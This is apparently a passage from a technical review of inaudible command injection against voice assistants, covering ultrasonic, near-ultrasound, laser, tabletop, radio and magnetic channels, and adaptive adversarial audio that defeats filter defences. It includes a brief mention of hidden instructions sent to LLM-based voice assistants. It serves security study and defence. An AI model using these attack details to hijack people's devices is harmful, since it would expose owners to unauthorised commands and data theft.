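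Precision depends on how common attacks are, and they made up more than half of this collection. If the second pair of figures describes the whole collection, and hours can stand in for numbers of commands, the detector flagged about 3 per cent of genuine speech. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would then have one flagged roughly every other day. Attacks are rare in an ordinary home, so almost every alarm there would be false. False alarms may be tolerable if the device only asks for confirmation, but less so if it ignores the command.

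Before settling on LipRead, which needs only one microphone, the team tried two methods that use several. One compared how fast the sound weakened from one microphone to the next, and distinguished attacks well until the team sent two beams from opposite directions. The other looked for separate loudspeakers, so it could not catch an attack from a single one. Later software detectors use other evidence. For example, *Learning Normality is Enough*, by Li, Ji and colleagues, describes a detector that looks for recordings that differ from normal ones, and reports an equal error rate (the point where misses and false alarms are equally frequent) of 2.23 per cent across 24 devices.

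### Can an attacker remove the trace?

LipRead assumes that an attacker knows how the detector works, and argues that evading it would still be difficult. The obvious countermeasure is to cancel the trace at the microphone by playing −*v*² as low-frequency sound. But this sound and the ultrasound travel differently through a room, and an attacker who does not know both paths cannot match the two precisely enough. The attacker could instead add noise to spoil the correlation, but noise strong enough to do that also raises the low-frequency power, which reveals the attack.

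The team tested this with 4,000 disguised attacks and 450 words spoken by people. Power and correlation alone separated most attacks from genuine speech, but some were too close, so the team added the skew. In a later test with four kinds of added noise, overall accuracy stayed above 99 per cent.

This is good evidence that the detector works against an attacker who adds random noise, as 3,500 of the 4,000 attempts did. It is weaker evidence that the detector works against a determined attacker, because only 500 attempts used carefully designed distortions, and the people who built the detector devised all of them. The team also considered mainly what an attacker could add to a standard signal, but an attacker might instead find a different signal that leaves less of a trace.

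The assumption that the paths are unknown is reasonable when the attacker is a stranger outside a house. It is weaker when the loudspeaker and microphone are in the same phone, because an attacker can buy the same model and measure it. But a phone's loudspeaker produces very little sound below 50 Hz, so cancellation would still be difficult.

Roy, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof. They tried to model the trace mathematically, but speech and real noise vary too much. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019), a review of security and privacy in these products, raises the same objection and adds that the method covers only voice commands. For example, the method would not recognise ultrasonic jamming, because jamming noise lacks the structure of speech.

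### Commands from an ordinary loudspeaker

In NUIT, short for "near-ultrasound inaudible trojan", the attacker hides a signal in an app, a web page or the soundtrack of a video, and the victim's own device plays it. The attacker therefore doesn't need to be nearby or own a special loudspeaker.

Ordinary loudspeakers cannot play the ultrasound used in earlier attacks. The electronics that drive them typically run at 44,100 samples a second, which limits the output to about 22 kHz. Xia and colleagues take 16 kHz as the point above which most people hear little, which leaves a band 6 kHz wide. They found that Siri needed speech frequencies up to 6 kHz to recognise its wake phrase, while the other assistants needed only 4 kHz.

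Ordinary amplitude modulation does not fit into this band. It puts one copy of the speech just above the carrier and a mirror image just below, so 6 kHz of speech takes up 12 kHz, and the mirror image would fall in the audible range. NUIT transmits only one of the two, an old radio technique called single-sideband modulation. The microphone can still recover the command from the difference in frequency between the carrier and the remaining copy.

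Zhang and colleagues had expected carriers below 20 kHz to fail because the front end's low-pass filter does not remove them, so the carrier stays in the recording with the command. Xia and colleagues found that the remaining carrier did not matter, because the recogniser ignores frequencies above the range of speech. The single sideband solved a separate problem by fitting the signal into the range an ordinary loudspeaker can play.

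NUIT only partly fits the usual definition of an out-of-band signal. Most microphones are rated up to 20 kHz, so they are meant to sense much of the band it uses. It still belongs with the ultrasonic attacks because the microphone's nonlinearity creates the command. It is also less reliably inaudible. Xia and colleagues accept that some young people may hear it, and they base their claim of inaudibility on the hearing curve, not on a test with listeners.

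### How well near-ultrasound works

In tests on 17 device models, 10 accepted commands from their own loudspeaker and 16 from another device. Commands from a device's own loudspeaker must be short, because the assistant mutes or lowers the sound soon after it detects the wake phrase. The shortest delay the team measured was 0.77 seconds. The assistant's spoken reply can also alert the owner. Of the 10 models open to this attack, only three iPhones let the attacker silence the reply and continue, because Siri's voice had a separate volume setting.

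Between devices, the range depended on both the loudspeaker and the target. The table gives the greatest distances at which at least 80 per cent of attempts succeeded, for four of the 13 loudspeakers and four of the 11 targets:

| Loudspeaker | iPhone XR | Galaxy S9 | LG V35 phone | Echo Dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 cm | 6 cm | 50 cm | 6 cm |
| iMac computer | 13 cm | 30 cm | 390 cm | 50 cm |
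| Ford Fusion car stereo | 30 cm | 82 cm | 320 cm | 210 cm |
| Samsung television | 35 cm | 80 cm | 460 cm | 350 cm |

A television could plausibly control a smart speaker across a small room, but a phone would have to be almost touching another phone to control it. No loudspeaker successfully attacked a Siri device from more than 46 cm away. Attacks from the LG phone failed on every device because its loudspeaker plays frequencies above 16 kHz poorly.

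The LG phone was also by far the easiest target for an iPhone's loudspeaker. Xia and colleagues used this pair for their other tests between devices, so those results favour the attack. With the two phones 25 cm apart in café-level noise, the LG phone accepted 80 per cent of wake phrases and 40 per cent of commands. When an iPhone attacked itself in the same noise, the rates were 90 and 70 per cent. Background music in the same audio file could also drown out the signal, so the team placed the signal in silent passages.

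Audio compression sometimes protects a device by accident. MP3 encoding discards much of the sound above 16 kHz, and at a common quality setting this stopped attacks on Siri. It did not stop attacks on Google Assistant, Alexa or Cortana, which need a narrower range of speech frequencies. AAC, another common compressed format, protected none of the vulnerable devices.

Only the iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack completely, and it had also resisted DolphinAttack. To find out why, the team played an 18 kHz tone at increasing levels to this phone and to an iPhone X. The iPhone X became nonlinear at 73 dB, whereas the 6 Plus stayed linear up to 115 dB. They attribute the difference to a lower-gain amplifier in the 6 Plus. However, they measured finished recordings, so they cannot separate the amplifier's effect from that of the microphone, where Zhang and colleagues had already found demodulation.

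The resistant iPhone 6 Plus was also worse at recognising quiet speech. When the team played a quiet spoken command from 50 cm away, the iPhone X and XR recognised it every time, while the 6 Plus woke in only 10 per cent of attempts and never understood the command. If lower gain explains both the resistance and the poor recognition, a manufacturer could not copy this protection without making the assistant harder to use.

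Near-ultrasound remains a threat. In *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues used it to deliver hidden instructions to voice assistants built on large language models.

### Does NUIT escape LipRead?

Xia and colleagues say that it does. With a single sideband, apart from a constant, the microphone records

*v* + (*v*² + *v̂*²)/2

where *v̂* is the speech with every frequency shifted by a quarter of a cycle. They argue that *v̂*² cancels the energy of *v*², and they show a spectrogram, a picture of frequencies over time, in which the trace below 50 Hz is missing from one wake phrase.

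The algebra supports only half of this argument. In the example of tones at 200 and 210 Hz, *v*² contains tones at 10, 400, 410 and 420 Hz. The square of the shifted speech contains the same four tones, with the signs of the three higher ones reversed. Adding the two squares cancels the higher tones and doubles the one at 10 Hz. A single sideband should therefore remove much of the higher-frequency distortion that Zhang and colleagues used to detect attacks. It should also make LipRead's low-frequency trace stronger relative to the command.

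The spectrogram must have another explanation. The attack may have been too quiet for the trace to rise above the noise, or the phone's electronics may have removed very low frequencies. Xia and colleagues do not report running LipRead's classifier on their recordings, so the claim that it fails against NUIT still needs to be tested.

Their own detector uses the carrier that the front end fails to remove. It splits a recording at 16 kHz, squares the upper part to imitate the microphone, and checks whether the result matches the speech in the lower part. A strong match means the speech came from near-ultrasound. This works only if the recording preserves frequencies above 16 kHz, so it cannot detect a conventional ultrasonic attack whose carrier the low-pass filter has removed.

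The detector made no mistakes on 300 recordings of wake phrases from one iPhone model, 200 of which were attacks. Only 100 were genuine, so the result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. The team tested it on saved recordings because they could not install it in the assistants. All the human speech came from 5 cm away, much closer than someone talking to a phone across a room.

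## Commands sent by laser light, through solid surfaces and by radio waves

Ultrasound in air spreads out, weakens with distance and stops at a closed window. Researchers have also sent commands to microphones by laser light, by vibrating a tabletop and by radio waves. The route determines both how far an attack reaches and which defences can work. A command sent through a table still depends on the microphone's nonlinearity, but one sent by laser would work even on a perfectly linear microphone.

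### How light becomes a recording

The attacker in *Light Commands* varies the brightness of a laser beam in step with the sound wave of a spoken command. A beam cannot be darker than off, so the attacker adds the variation to a steady brightness:

P(t) = P₀·(1 + m·v(t))

P₀ is the average power, v(t) is the speech scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and m is the depth of the variation, at most 1. When the team shone a 5-milliwatt (mW) beam carrying a 1 kHz tone into a MEMS microphone, the microphone produced a 1 kHz wave without noticeable distortion. Larger variations in the beam gave proportionally larger outputs. The microphone responded to light varying at frequencies across the whole audible range, and blue and red light worked about equally well.

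To find out which part of the microphone was responding, the team opened one and aimed a laser spot 0.2 mm wide at its components. The strongest signal came from the chip that turns the membrane's movement into a voltage, where less than 0.1 mW of light drove the output to its maximum. Light frees electric charge in a semiconductor, and the chip processes the resulting current as if it came from the membrane. Covering the chip with opaque resin removed this signal, but light on the membrane still produced one. The membrane contains no transistors, so the team think light makes it vibrate, an effect known since Alexander Graham Bell's experiments in 1880. Xiao and colleagues' explanation, that heat causes movement, therefore covers only part of the attack.

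Light is a wave of very high frequency, so it acts as a carrier, and the microphone demodulates it by absorbing it, because the current and the heat both follow the light's power directly. The squared term in the microphone's response is not involved, so the recording should not contain the *v*² by-product that LipRead's detector looks for. An analogue low-pass filter does not help either, because the voltage already varies at speech frequencies and contains no high-frequency carrier to remove.

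### How far the laser reached

The team tested 17 devices, including smart speakers, phones, a tablet, a security camera and a thermostat. They counted a success only if a device correctly recognised four different commands three times in a row. These are the results for eight of the devices:

| Device | Least power needed at 30 cm | Greatest range at 5 mW | Greatest range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
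| Google Home speaker | 0.5 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Ecobee 4 thermostat | 1.7 mW | 70 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Plus speaker, second generation | 2.9 mW | 50 m | At least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini speaker | 16 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Not tested | 10 m |
| Echo speaker | 25 mW | Not tested | At least 50 m |
| Pixel 2 phone | 46 mW | Not tested | 5 m |
| Galaxy S9 phone | 60 mW | Not tested | 5 m |

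The ranges at 60 mW stop at 50 metres because the team tested the stronger beam in a shorter corridor for safety. Five of the 17 devices responded to 5 mW or less, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States. However, some of the pointers the team bought with a 5 mW label emitted up to 1 watt.

Hardware explains much of the variation, but software matters too. One Facebook device ran two voice assistants on the same microphone but needed 1 mW for Alexa and 6 mW for Facebook's own assistant. A device could abruptly stop responding near the limit of its range. The Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

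In these corridor tests, the microphones faced the laser directly. In a more realistic test, the team placed a Google Home upright near a fourth-floor window and aimed a 5 mW beam at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. Commands got through the closed double-glazed window, although wind shook the laser and the light struck the top-facing microphones at a shallow angle. The team report no success rate for this test, so it shows only that the attack is possible.

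### Line of sight and aim

A laser attacker must see the microphone's opening and hit it with the beam. An opaque obstacle blocks the beam, and the team expect that thick fabric, such as the cover of Apple's HomePod, might also block it. Phones and watches are harder targets than smart speakers because people move them around. But an attacker who can see a device can also tell from its indicator lights whether it accepted the command.

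A wider beam makes aiming easier but needs more power. With a 1-watt source, the team lit up an entire Google Home from 10 metres away. An invisible infrared beam worked from 30 cm, but the team did not try it at longer range because of the danger to eyes. A simpler version of the equipment, made mostly from consumer parts, also reached 110 metres once the team fitted a better lens, so *SUAD* is only partly right to describe the equipment for laser attacks as expensive.

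Protections that act after recognition did not stop the attack. The team trained three phones and a tablet on a woman's voice, and for each device found a match among a speech synthesiser's 18 English voices. Like Siri in 2017, the devices checked the speaker's voice only in the wake phrase. One smart lock required a PIN but did not limit wrong guesses, so a synthetic voice could try every four-digit code in 36 hours.

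### Keeping the light out

The team proposed three kinds of remedy but tested none. A device could ask a random question before acting, which would stop an attacker who cannot hear the question through a closed window, but this would make the assistant slower to use.

Software could instead compare the signals from a device's microphones, because sound reaches all of them but a narrow laser beam reaches only one. Every device in the study had several microphones, yet each obeyed a command that only one microphone picked up. This check would catch a single narrow beam, but an attacker could light all the microphones with a wide beam or several lasers.

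The third remedy is an opaque barrier in front of the membrane, shaped so that sound can travel around it. Unlike the other two, it acts before the false signal becomes a voltage. The barrier would have to block infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light. Researchers have designed microphones with plates or shutters of this kind, mainly to protect the membrane from sudden changes in pressure. Some manufacturers cover the chip with opaque resin, but that leaves the membrane exposed.

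### Ultrasound through a tabletop

In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent ultrasonic commands through tables to phones lying on them. A small disc fixed under the table makes the tabletop vibrate too slightly to feel. The waves travel within the tabletop in all directions, enter the phone's body and shake its microphone. The microphone then demodulates the command, as in DolphinAttack.

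To confirm that commands were travelling through the table, the team covered a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. This blocked an ultrasonic command sent through the air but not one sent through the table. Whether the phone lay face up or face down made almost no difference.

The attack worked on 15 of 17 phone models. The two that resisted, a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both have curved backs. The Samsung still resisted after the team installed the same operating system as on a vulnerable phone, so they attribute the resistance to the shape and materials of the body. The iPhone 6 Plus was vulnerable, although it resisted DolphinAttack well and NUIT completely. Its amplifier may need stronger ultrasound before it becomes nonlinear, and ultrasound sent through a table may be strong enough.

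Solids extend the range partly because sound in a plate spreads in two dimensions instead of three. Ignoring losses in the material, doubling the distance reduces the sound's amplitude to about 71 per cent and the recovered command's amplitude to a half. In open air, the recovered command's amplitude falls to a quarter.

The longest range that Yan and colleagues report is 9.1 metres, along an aluminium strip 15 cm wide and 0.3 mm thick, the longest they could buy. Every command succeeded at 1.5 watts, and more than 80 per cent did at 0.75 watts. They point out that LipRead needed 6 watts for a similar distance, but a narrow strip favours the attacker more than an ordinary table does, because the waves can hardly spread sideways.

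### What the surface does to the signal

Sound loses energy wherever it passes from one material to another. How much gets through depends on each material's acoustic impedance Z, its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. The share of the energy that crosses is

T = 4Z₁Z₂/(Z₁ + Z₂)²

If the impedances are equal, T is 1 and all the sound energy crosses. From air into glass, T is only about 0.0001, so a window stops airborne ultrasound, and the attacker fixes the disc directly to the table. For a glass phone, Yan and colleagues calculate that T is 0.94 to 1 on a glass table, but 0.31 to 0.46 on medium-density fibreboard (MDF), a common material for cheap furniture.

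Solids also distort the signal, because different frequencies travel at different speeds. This is called dispersion. For the bending waves in a thin plate, the speed is roughly

v = [E·h²·ω²/(12ρ(1 − ν²))]^(1/4)

where E is the material's stiffness, h the plate's thickness, ρ its density, ν its Poisson ratio (how much it narrows when stretched) and ω is 2π times the frequency. *SUAD* prints the formula without the square on h, but only h² gives a result in units of speed. Speed therefore grows with the square root of frequency, so a wave at 29 kHz travels about 18 per cent faster than one at 21 kHz.

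Ordinary amplitude modulation puts one copy of the speech above the carrier frequency and its mirror image below. Dispersion shifts the two out of step, so they partly cancel when the microphone combines them. The loss is greatest for high speech frequencies and long distances.

The *SUAD* team tried to correct for the table's distortion in advance. Microphones hidden with the transmitter pick up the sound of the phone being put down, and software uses the small differences in arrival time to estimate how far away the phone is. A neural network then imitates the owner's voice and alters the command so that the distortion roughly undoes the change. On six smartphones, the median success rate was above 89.8 per cent for waking the assistant and above 82.8 per cent for complete commands. When the team ran SurfingAttack for comparison, its median for waking the assistant was at most 74 per cent.

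These are the greatest distances that the two teams report:

| Tabletop | SurfingAttack, original tests | SurfingAttack, *SUAD* team's tests | SUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | At least 85 cm | 95 cm | 145 cm |
| Steel | At least 95 cm | 49 cm | 121 cm |
| MDF | 50 cm | 45 cm | 113 cm |
| Plastic | Failed | 55 cm | 127 cm |
| Wood | Not tested | 110 cm | 158 cm |

The original distances for glass and steel are minimums because the tables ended there. The two sets of SurfingAttack results disagree on steel and plastic, so the phones, transmitters or sheets of material must have differed in ways that affected the results. The *SUAD* team trained their network on the same table materials they used in the tests. Their correction probably helps, but its advantage could be smaller on an unfamiliar table. Dispersion does not always ruin a command, since SurfingAttack worked at 9.1 metres on aluminium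 without such a correction.

### Obstacles on and around the table

Objects on a table barely affect ultrasound travelling through the table. At 50 cm, the *SUAD* team found that larger obstacles made DolphinAttack less successful but had little effect on SurfingAttack or SUAD. Background noise did not matter much either. At the noise level of a restaurant or airport, a phone 30 cm from SurfingAttack's transmitter accepted every wake phrase and 80 per cent of commands. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the signal's energy staying inside the table. But the noise reaches the microphone through the air, so the recovered command must have been strong.

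Soft layers are a greater obstacle. Three sheets of paper under the phone reduced SurfingAttack's success rate to 75 per cent, and one tablecloth with a fibrous backing reduced it to zero. Phone cases made little difference.

Thick tabletops also weaken the attack, although more power can compensate. SurfingAttack failed completely through 13 mm of aluminium, but when the team roughly tripled the voltage, it succeeded every time, even through 38 mm. At the higher of two voltages, SUAD succeeded 84 per cent of the time through a 10 mm wooden board but only about 33 per cent of the time through a 20 mm board, which is closer to the thickness of an ordinary desk. Neither team tested the walls of a building.

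SurfingAttack also failed on the Amazon Echo and Google Home speakers. Yan and colleagues think the signal loses too much energy between the table and the microphones, which are spread around a tall case. The attack worked only on phones, whereas smart speakers were the easiest devices to control by laser.

An attacker who hides a transmitter under a table can also hide a microphone there to pick up the assistant's replies. Yan and colleagues used this setup to hold whole conversations with an assistant. They first told the phone to lower its volume, so that in a quiet laboratory its replies could not be heard above the background noise beyond 50 cm, and then had it read out a security code from a text message. Five volunteers who did not look at their screens noticed nothing. However, the attacker needs access to the table beforehand.

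The simplest proposed remedy is to put the phone on a soft cloth. Other proposals are to mount microphones so that the phone's body passes on less ultrasonic vibration, and to check recordings for unusual energy between 10 and 20 kHz. That check distinguished 54 attacks from genuine speech, but it cannot work on phones that filter out those frequencies.

### Wires as unintended antennas

In 2013, Foo Kune and colleagues showed that radio waves picked up by a sensor's wiring can create false readings. They also used low-power signals to make heart implants withhold pacing or deliver shocks. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, the copper tracks on circuit boards act as weak antennas, which an attacker can use to change the audio a microphone appears to record.

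Kasmi and Lopes Esteves (2015) used radio waves to send commands to voice assistants. According to Yan and colleagues, an amplitude-modulated radio signal entered a smartphone through its headphone cable without making any sound, and the phone treated the result as a spoken command.

Either the amplifier or the converter can demodulate the radio carrier. In the converter, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point to the voltage comparators and the diodes that protect the input from static electricity. These parts are nonlinear, so they recover the command from the carrier much as a nonlinear microphone recovers one from ultrasound.

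Later attacks used magnetic fields and power cables. *SUAD* gives a range of 5 cm for a 2023 attack by Dai and colleagues that makes wireless chargers produce voice signals. It gives less than 6 cm for MagBackdoor (2023), which uses a magnetic field to make the target's own loudspeaker emit the command. It also lists GhostTalk (2022) as a magnetic attack with the same limit, although GhostTalk's title refers to the power line. An attack through a cable depends less on distance than on access to the charger or socket.

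### Comparing the channels

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SenTrojan*, compare lasers, ultrasound, audible sound and electromagnetic signals as ways to switch on malicious circuits hidden in a sensor before it is sold. They judge that lasers have the longest range, followed by ultrasound, but that lasers are the hardest to use because the spot is visible and needs precise aim. Electromagnetic signals work only close to the source, but on the widest variety of sensors, because most sensors have wiring that can pick them up.

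The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and it covers sensors in general. Its first two places agree with the distances achieved against speech recognisers. Its placing of electromagnetic signals differs from the view of Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, who expected them in theory to reach further than light or sound. Both can be right, because radio waves travel far but small wires collect so little of their energy that an attacker needs either high power or a short distance.

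| Channel | Longest reported range | Aim and obstacles | What recovers the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound in air | 19.8 m | Needs a mostly clear path; closed windows stop it | Nonlinearity of the microphone and amplifier |
| Laser light | 110 m | Needs line of sight and exact aim; passes through clear glass | Absorption by the chip and membrane |
| Ultrasound in a solid | 9.1 m on an aluminium strip, 1.6 m on an ordinary tabletop material | Needs no aim, but the device must lie on the surface; soft cloth can stop it | Nonlinearity of the microphone and amplifier |
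| Radio waves on wires | Depends on power and wiring | Needs little aim; shielding weakens it | Nonlinearity of the amplifier or converter |
| Magnetic field on a loudspeaker | Under 6 cm | Must be almost touching the device | None needed, if the loudspeaker plays the command as sound |

The last column determines where a filter would have to go. Radio signals are the only ones in the table that an electrical filter could stop. The filter would have to remove the carrier before the signal reaches the amplifier, and any wiring after the filter would need shielding to keep it from picking up the carrier again.

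Blocking ultrasound requires a mechanical filter, because no electrical part can come before the microphone. This could be a cover or mounting that passes speech but damps faster vibrations. Only an opaque barrier helps against light. A single barrier is unlikely to stop all of these attacks, since ultrasound may pass around a plate that blocks light, and metal shielding around the wires stops neither light nor ultrasound.

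## Smoothing the recorded waveform with median, mean and low-pass filters

Manufacturers have to build covers and shields into a device before selling it, but software can be changed at any time, so many proposed defences leave the microphone alone and clean up the recording. The simplest use standard signal-processing tools: median, mean and low-pass filters, a lower sampling rate, and coarser rounding of the samples. Researchers tried these on in-band perturbations with some success, until attackers began to take the filters into account. A command sent by ultrasound or laser poses a more basic problem because it already has the same form as speech when it reaches a software filter.

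### What the filters do to the samples

If five consecutive samples are 2, 3, 9, 4 and 3, a three-sample window centred on the 9 contains 3, 9 and 4. A median filter replaces the 9 with the middle value, 4, and a mean filter replaces it with the average, 5.33. Applied to all three inner samples, the median filter gives 3, 4, 4 and the mean filter gives 4.67, 5.33, 5.33. The median filter therefore removes an isolated spike, while the mean filter spreads it over the neighbouring samples.

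The effect of a mean filter on each frequency is easy to calculate. A pure tone has samples cos(θ*n*), where *n* counts the samples and θ = 2π*f*/*f*ₛ is the angle by which the wave advances from one sample to the next. Averaging three neighbours gives

[cos(θ(*n* − 1)) + cos(θ*n*) + cos(θ(*n* + 1))]/3 = cos(θ*n*)·(1 + 2cos θ)/3

The tone keeps its frequency, and its amplitude changes by the fixed factor (1 + 2cos θ)/3. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, the factor works out as follows:

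| Frequency | Amplitude kept |
|---|---|
| 300 Hz | 99.5% |
| 1 kHz | 95% |
| 2 kHz | 80% |
| 3 kHz | 59% |
| 4 kHz | 33% |
| 5.33 kHz | 0% |
| 8 kHz | 33%, with the wave turned upside down |

A mean filter is a crude low-pass filter. It removes a tone at 5.33 kHz but lets through a third of the amplitude of a tone at 8 kHz. A purpose-built low-pass filter can combine more neighbouring samples, with weights that give a sharper cutoff, and a band-pass filter also removes very low frequencies. A median filter has no fixed response at each frequency, because its effect on one tone depends on what else is in the recording.

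Downsampling also removes high frequencies. A recording at 16,000 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 8 kHz. Converting it to 12,000 samples a second and back leaves nothing above 6 kHz.

Quantization rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of *q*. With *q* = 256, a sample of 1,000 becomes 1,024. If an attacker adds 40 to the original sample, it still becomes 1,024, so rounding removes the change. But rounding can also magnify a change. A sample of 1,140 becomes 1,024, and with 40 added it becomes 1,280, a difference of 256.

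### Why a small perturbation is fragile

A recogniser scores candidate texts, and each score depends on every sample in the recording. For small changes, the attacker's gain in score is roughly *g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + …, where δᵢ is the change to sample *i* and *g*ᵢ is the score's sensitivity to that sample. If no sample may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving each one by the full ε in whichever direction increases the gain. Each sample contributes only a tiny gain, but these gains add up over the 16,000 samples in one second of audio.

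Smoothing disrupts this arrangement. If the best changes alternate (+1, −1, +1, −1), a three-sample mean turns each −1 into +⅓ and each +1 into −⅓. The perturbation is a third of its original size and pushes the score in the wrong direction.

Speech changes relatively slowly from sample to sample. *aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022) puts most of the frequencies in human speech between 300 and 3,000 Hz. The three-sample mean keeps at least 59 per cent of the amplitude in that range. The smoothed speech sounds duller, but a recogniser may still transcribe it correctly.

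Smoothing works only if much of the perturbation consists of rapid changes that the filter disrupts, and if the doctored recording only just produces the wrong text. An attacker can prevent the first by concentrating the perturbation at speech frequencies, and the second by making it stronger than needed to produce the wrong text.

### The early successes

*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) describes an early experiment in which Yang and colleagues tried local smoothing, downsampling and quantization on doctored recordings of single words. Alzantot and colleagues had devised the attack, which targeted a small recogniser with a limited vocabulary. Quantization with *q* = 256 worked best, restoring the original label of 63.8 per cent of the recordings.

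Low-pass filtering did better against a different attack. According to Rajaratnam and colleagues, it recovered the original label of 90.11 per cent of the recordings that Carlini and Wagner's attack had produced for DeepSpeech. The figure comes from a student course project at the University of Colorado. The filter also made the recogniser noticeably less accurate on ordinary speech, but they do not say by how much, so it is hard to weigh the benefit against the lost accuracy.

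In their own experiment, they passed 1,800 doctored and 1,800 ordinary recordings through a band-pass filter and raised an alarm whenever the recogniser's answer changed. The filter changed the answer for 40.6 per cent of the doctored recordings, so most of the perturbations survived it. 97.3 per cent of the alarms were correct, which implies that the filter changed the answer for only about 1 per cent of the ordinary recordings. Speex, a compression method designed for voices, changed the answer for 88.5 per cent of the doctored recordings and, by the same calculation, about 6 per cent of the ordinary ones.

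Rajaratnam and colleagues combined six such methods and found that the combination tended to miss doctored recordings whose average frequency the attack had raised less. The increase was 988 Hz for the recordings that escaped detection and 1,176 Hz for those that were caught. The two groups overlapped considerably, but the difference was statistically significant. They concluded that an attacker could defeat the defence by concentrating the perturbation at the frequencies of speech.

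In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), Yang and colleagues also report that quantization, smoothing and downsampling gave only a limited improvement against a more advanced attack. They instead propose checking whether the transcript of the first part of a recording matches the beginning of the full recording's transcript.

### How an attack optimises through a filter

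In all these successes, the attacker had prepared the recording for a recogniser without a filter. An adaptive attacker treats the filter as one more layer of the recogniser. A typical attack searches for the altered input *x*′ that minimises

‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c*·*J*(*F*(*x*′))

The first term measures how far *x*′ is from the original *x*. *F* is the model, *J* is large when the model's output is not what the attacker wants, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If the defender puts a filter *S* in front of the model, the attacker replaces *F*(*x*′) with *F*(*S*(*x*′)) and runs the same search.

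The search relies on calculating how a small change to each sample affects the final score. This is easy with a mean filter, since each input sample contributes a third of its value to each of three output samples. It is hardly more difficult with a median filter. In the example with 3, 9 and 4, the output equals the 4, so a small change to the 4 changes the output by the same amount, while a small change to the 9 has no effect. The search therefore alters the 4 and leaves the 9 unchanged.

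Rounding makes an attacker's search harder, because most small changes to a sample leave the rounded value the same. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, overcame this by testing the rounded version after every step of an ordinary search and restarting from several random points.

They applied these methods to image classifiers, using 100 test images from each of two collections and excluding any that the classifier already got wrong. With a median filter, the attack succeeded on every image. For handwritten digits, a filter three pixels square did not force the attacker to make larger changes. The average size of the perturbation was 1.29, compared with 1.38 without a filter. A filter five pixels square made the attack easier, reducing the average to 0.61. Rounding the digits to pure black and white raised the average to 3.86, but the attack still succeeded every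 time.

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, argue that defences for speech recognisers are limited partly because most are adapted from image processing and ignore the characteristics of audio. However, the mathematics of searching for an attack through a filter is the same in both fields, and Hossen and Hei conclude that attackers who know about these defences have broken them in audio as well.

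Hossen and Hei also studied the reverse case, in which the defender adds a perturbation to the sound and the attacker filters it to remove the perturbation. They perturbed audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, so that speech recognisers would fail to transcribe them. They then tried to remove the perturbations with quantization, downsampling, filtering and compression, and report that most of these methods either failed or were easy to circumvent.

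### FAKEBOB: attacking with the filter switched on

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, compared attackers who ignore a filter with attackers who work against it. They studied speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking instead of what the person says. Their attack, FAKEBOB, alters one person's recording so that the system attributes it to someone else. It submits many slightly different copies of the recording and uses only the scores the system returns to estimate which changes help. Without a defence, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

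Chen and colleagues ran their main filter tests on 100 recordings, using a system that either matched a voice to one of several enrolled speakers or rejected it. Without a filter, the system wrongly rejected 4.2 per cent of genuine speakers.

Some attackers prepared their recordings on the unfiltered system. When these recordings only just crossed the system's threshold, a median filter reduced the share that passed as some enrolled speaker from 99 per cent to nearly zero, but the system then rejected at least 35 per cent of genuine speakers. Downsampling to 90 per cent of the original rate was a better compromise. It reduced the attacks' success to 17 per cent and raised false rejections only to 6 per cent. Neither method stopped FAKEBOB recordings that scored well above the threshold.

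Other attackers targeted the filtered system directly. With a seven-sample median filter in place, FAKEBOB reached a 90 per cent success rate within 250 rounds of searching, compared with 90 rounds without a filter. The filter therefore less than tripled the number of rounds needed for most attacks, though the most difficult 9 per cent of recordings required a limit of 15,000 rounds.

Downsampling to half the original rate helped the attacker. Every attack succeeded within 200 rounds, whereas 1 per cent of attacks on the unprotected system still failed after 16,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that downsampling made the system worse at recognising speakers. If so, it would have separated impostors from genuine speakers less clearly, and a smaller change to the audio would have been enough for an attack to succeed.

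FAKEBOB's attacker did not need to know which filter the defender had chosen. The search used scores from the whole system, including the filter, so it adapted to whichever filter was in place. Hiding the scores or limiting the number of attempts would have made the search harder.

The quantization test failed for another reason. At every setting from *q* = 128 to *q* = 1,024, the system returned no result for genuine or altered voices, because an earlier stage found no speech in them. Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization is unsuitable as a defence here, but their result is weak evidence about quantization itself, because a mismatch of scale may have caused it. They capped each change at 0.002, which suggests that their software stored samples as numbers between −1 and 1. Rounding such numbers to multiples of 128 would silence the whole recording.

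Researchers have since tested against adaptive attacks more regularly. For example, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tests 22 transformations against seven attacks and also analyses how well the transformations withstand adaptive ones.

### Perturbations that resemble speech

Some attacks survive filtering without being designed to. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents two attacks that respond very differently to the same filters. Occam repeatedly queries an online speech service and uses only the final transcript to improve its perturbation. NI-Occam builds its perturbation on a separate recogniser, without contacting its target, by reconstructing the parts of a spoken command that matter most for recognition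 and blending them into another recording.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZQ-Attack. It lays a quiet copy of the spoken command over another recording, such as a song, then refines the mixture on several different recognisers so that the result does not depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Like NI-Occam, it makes no queries to its target.

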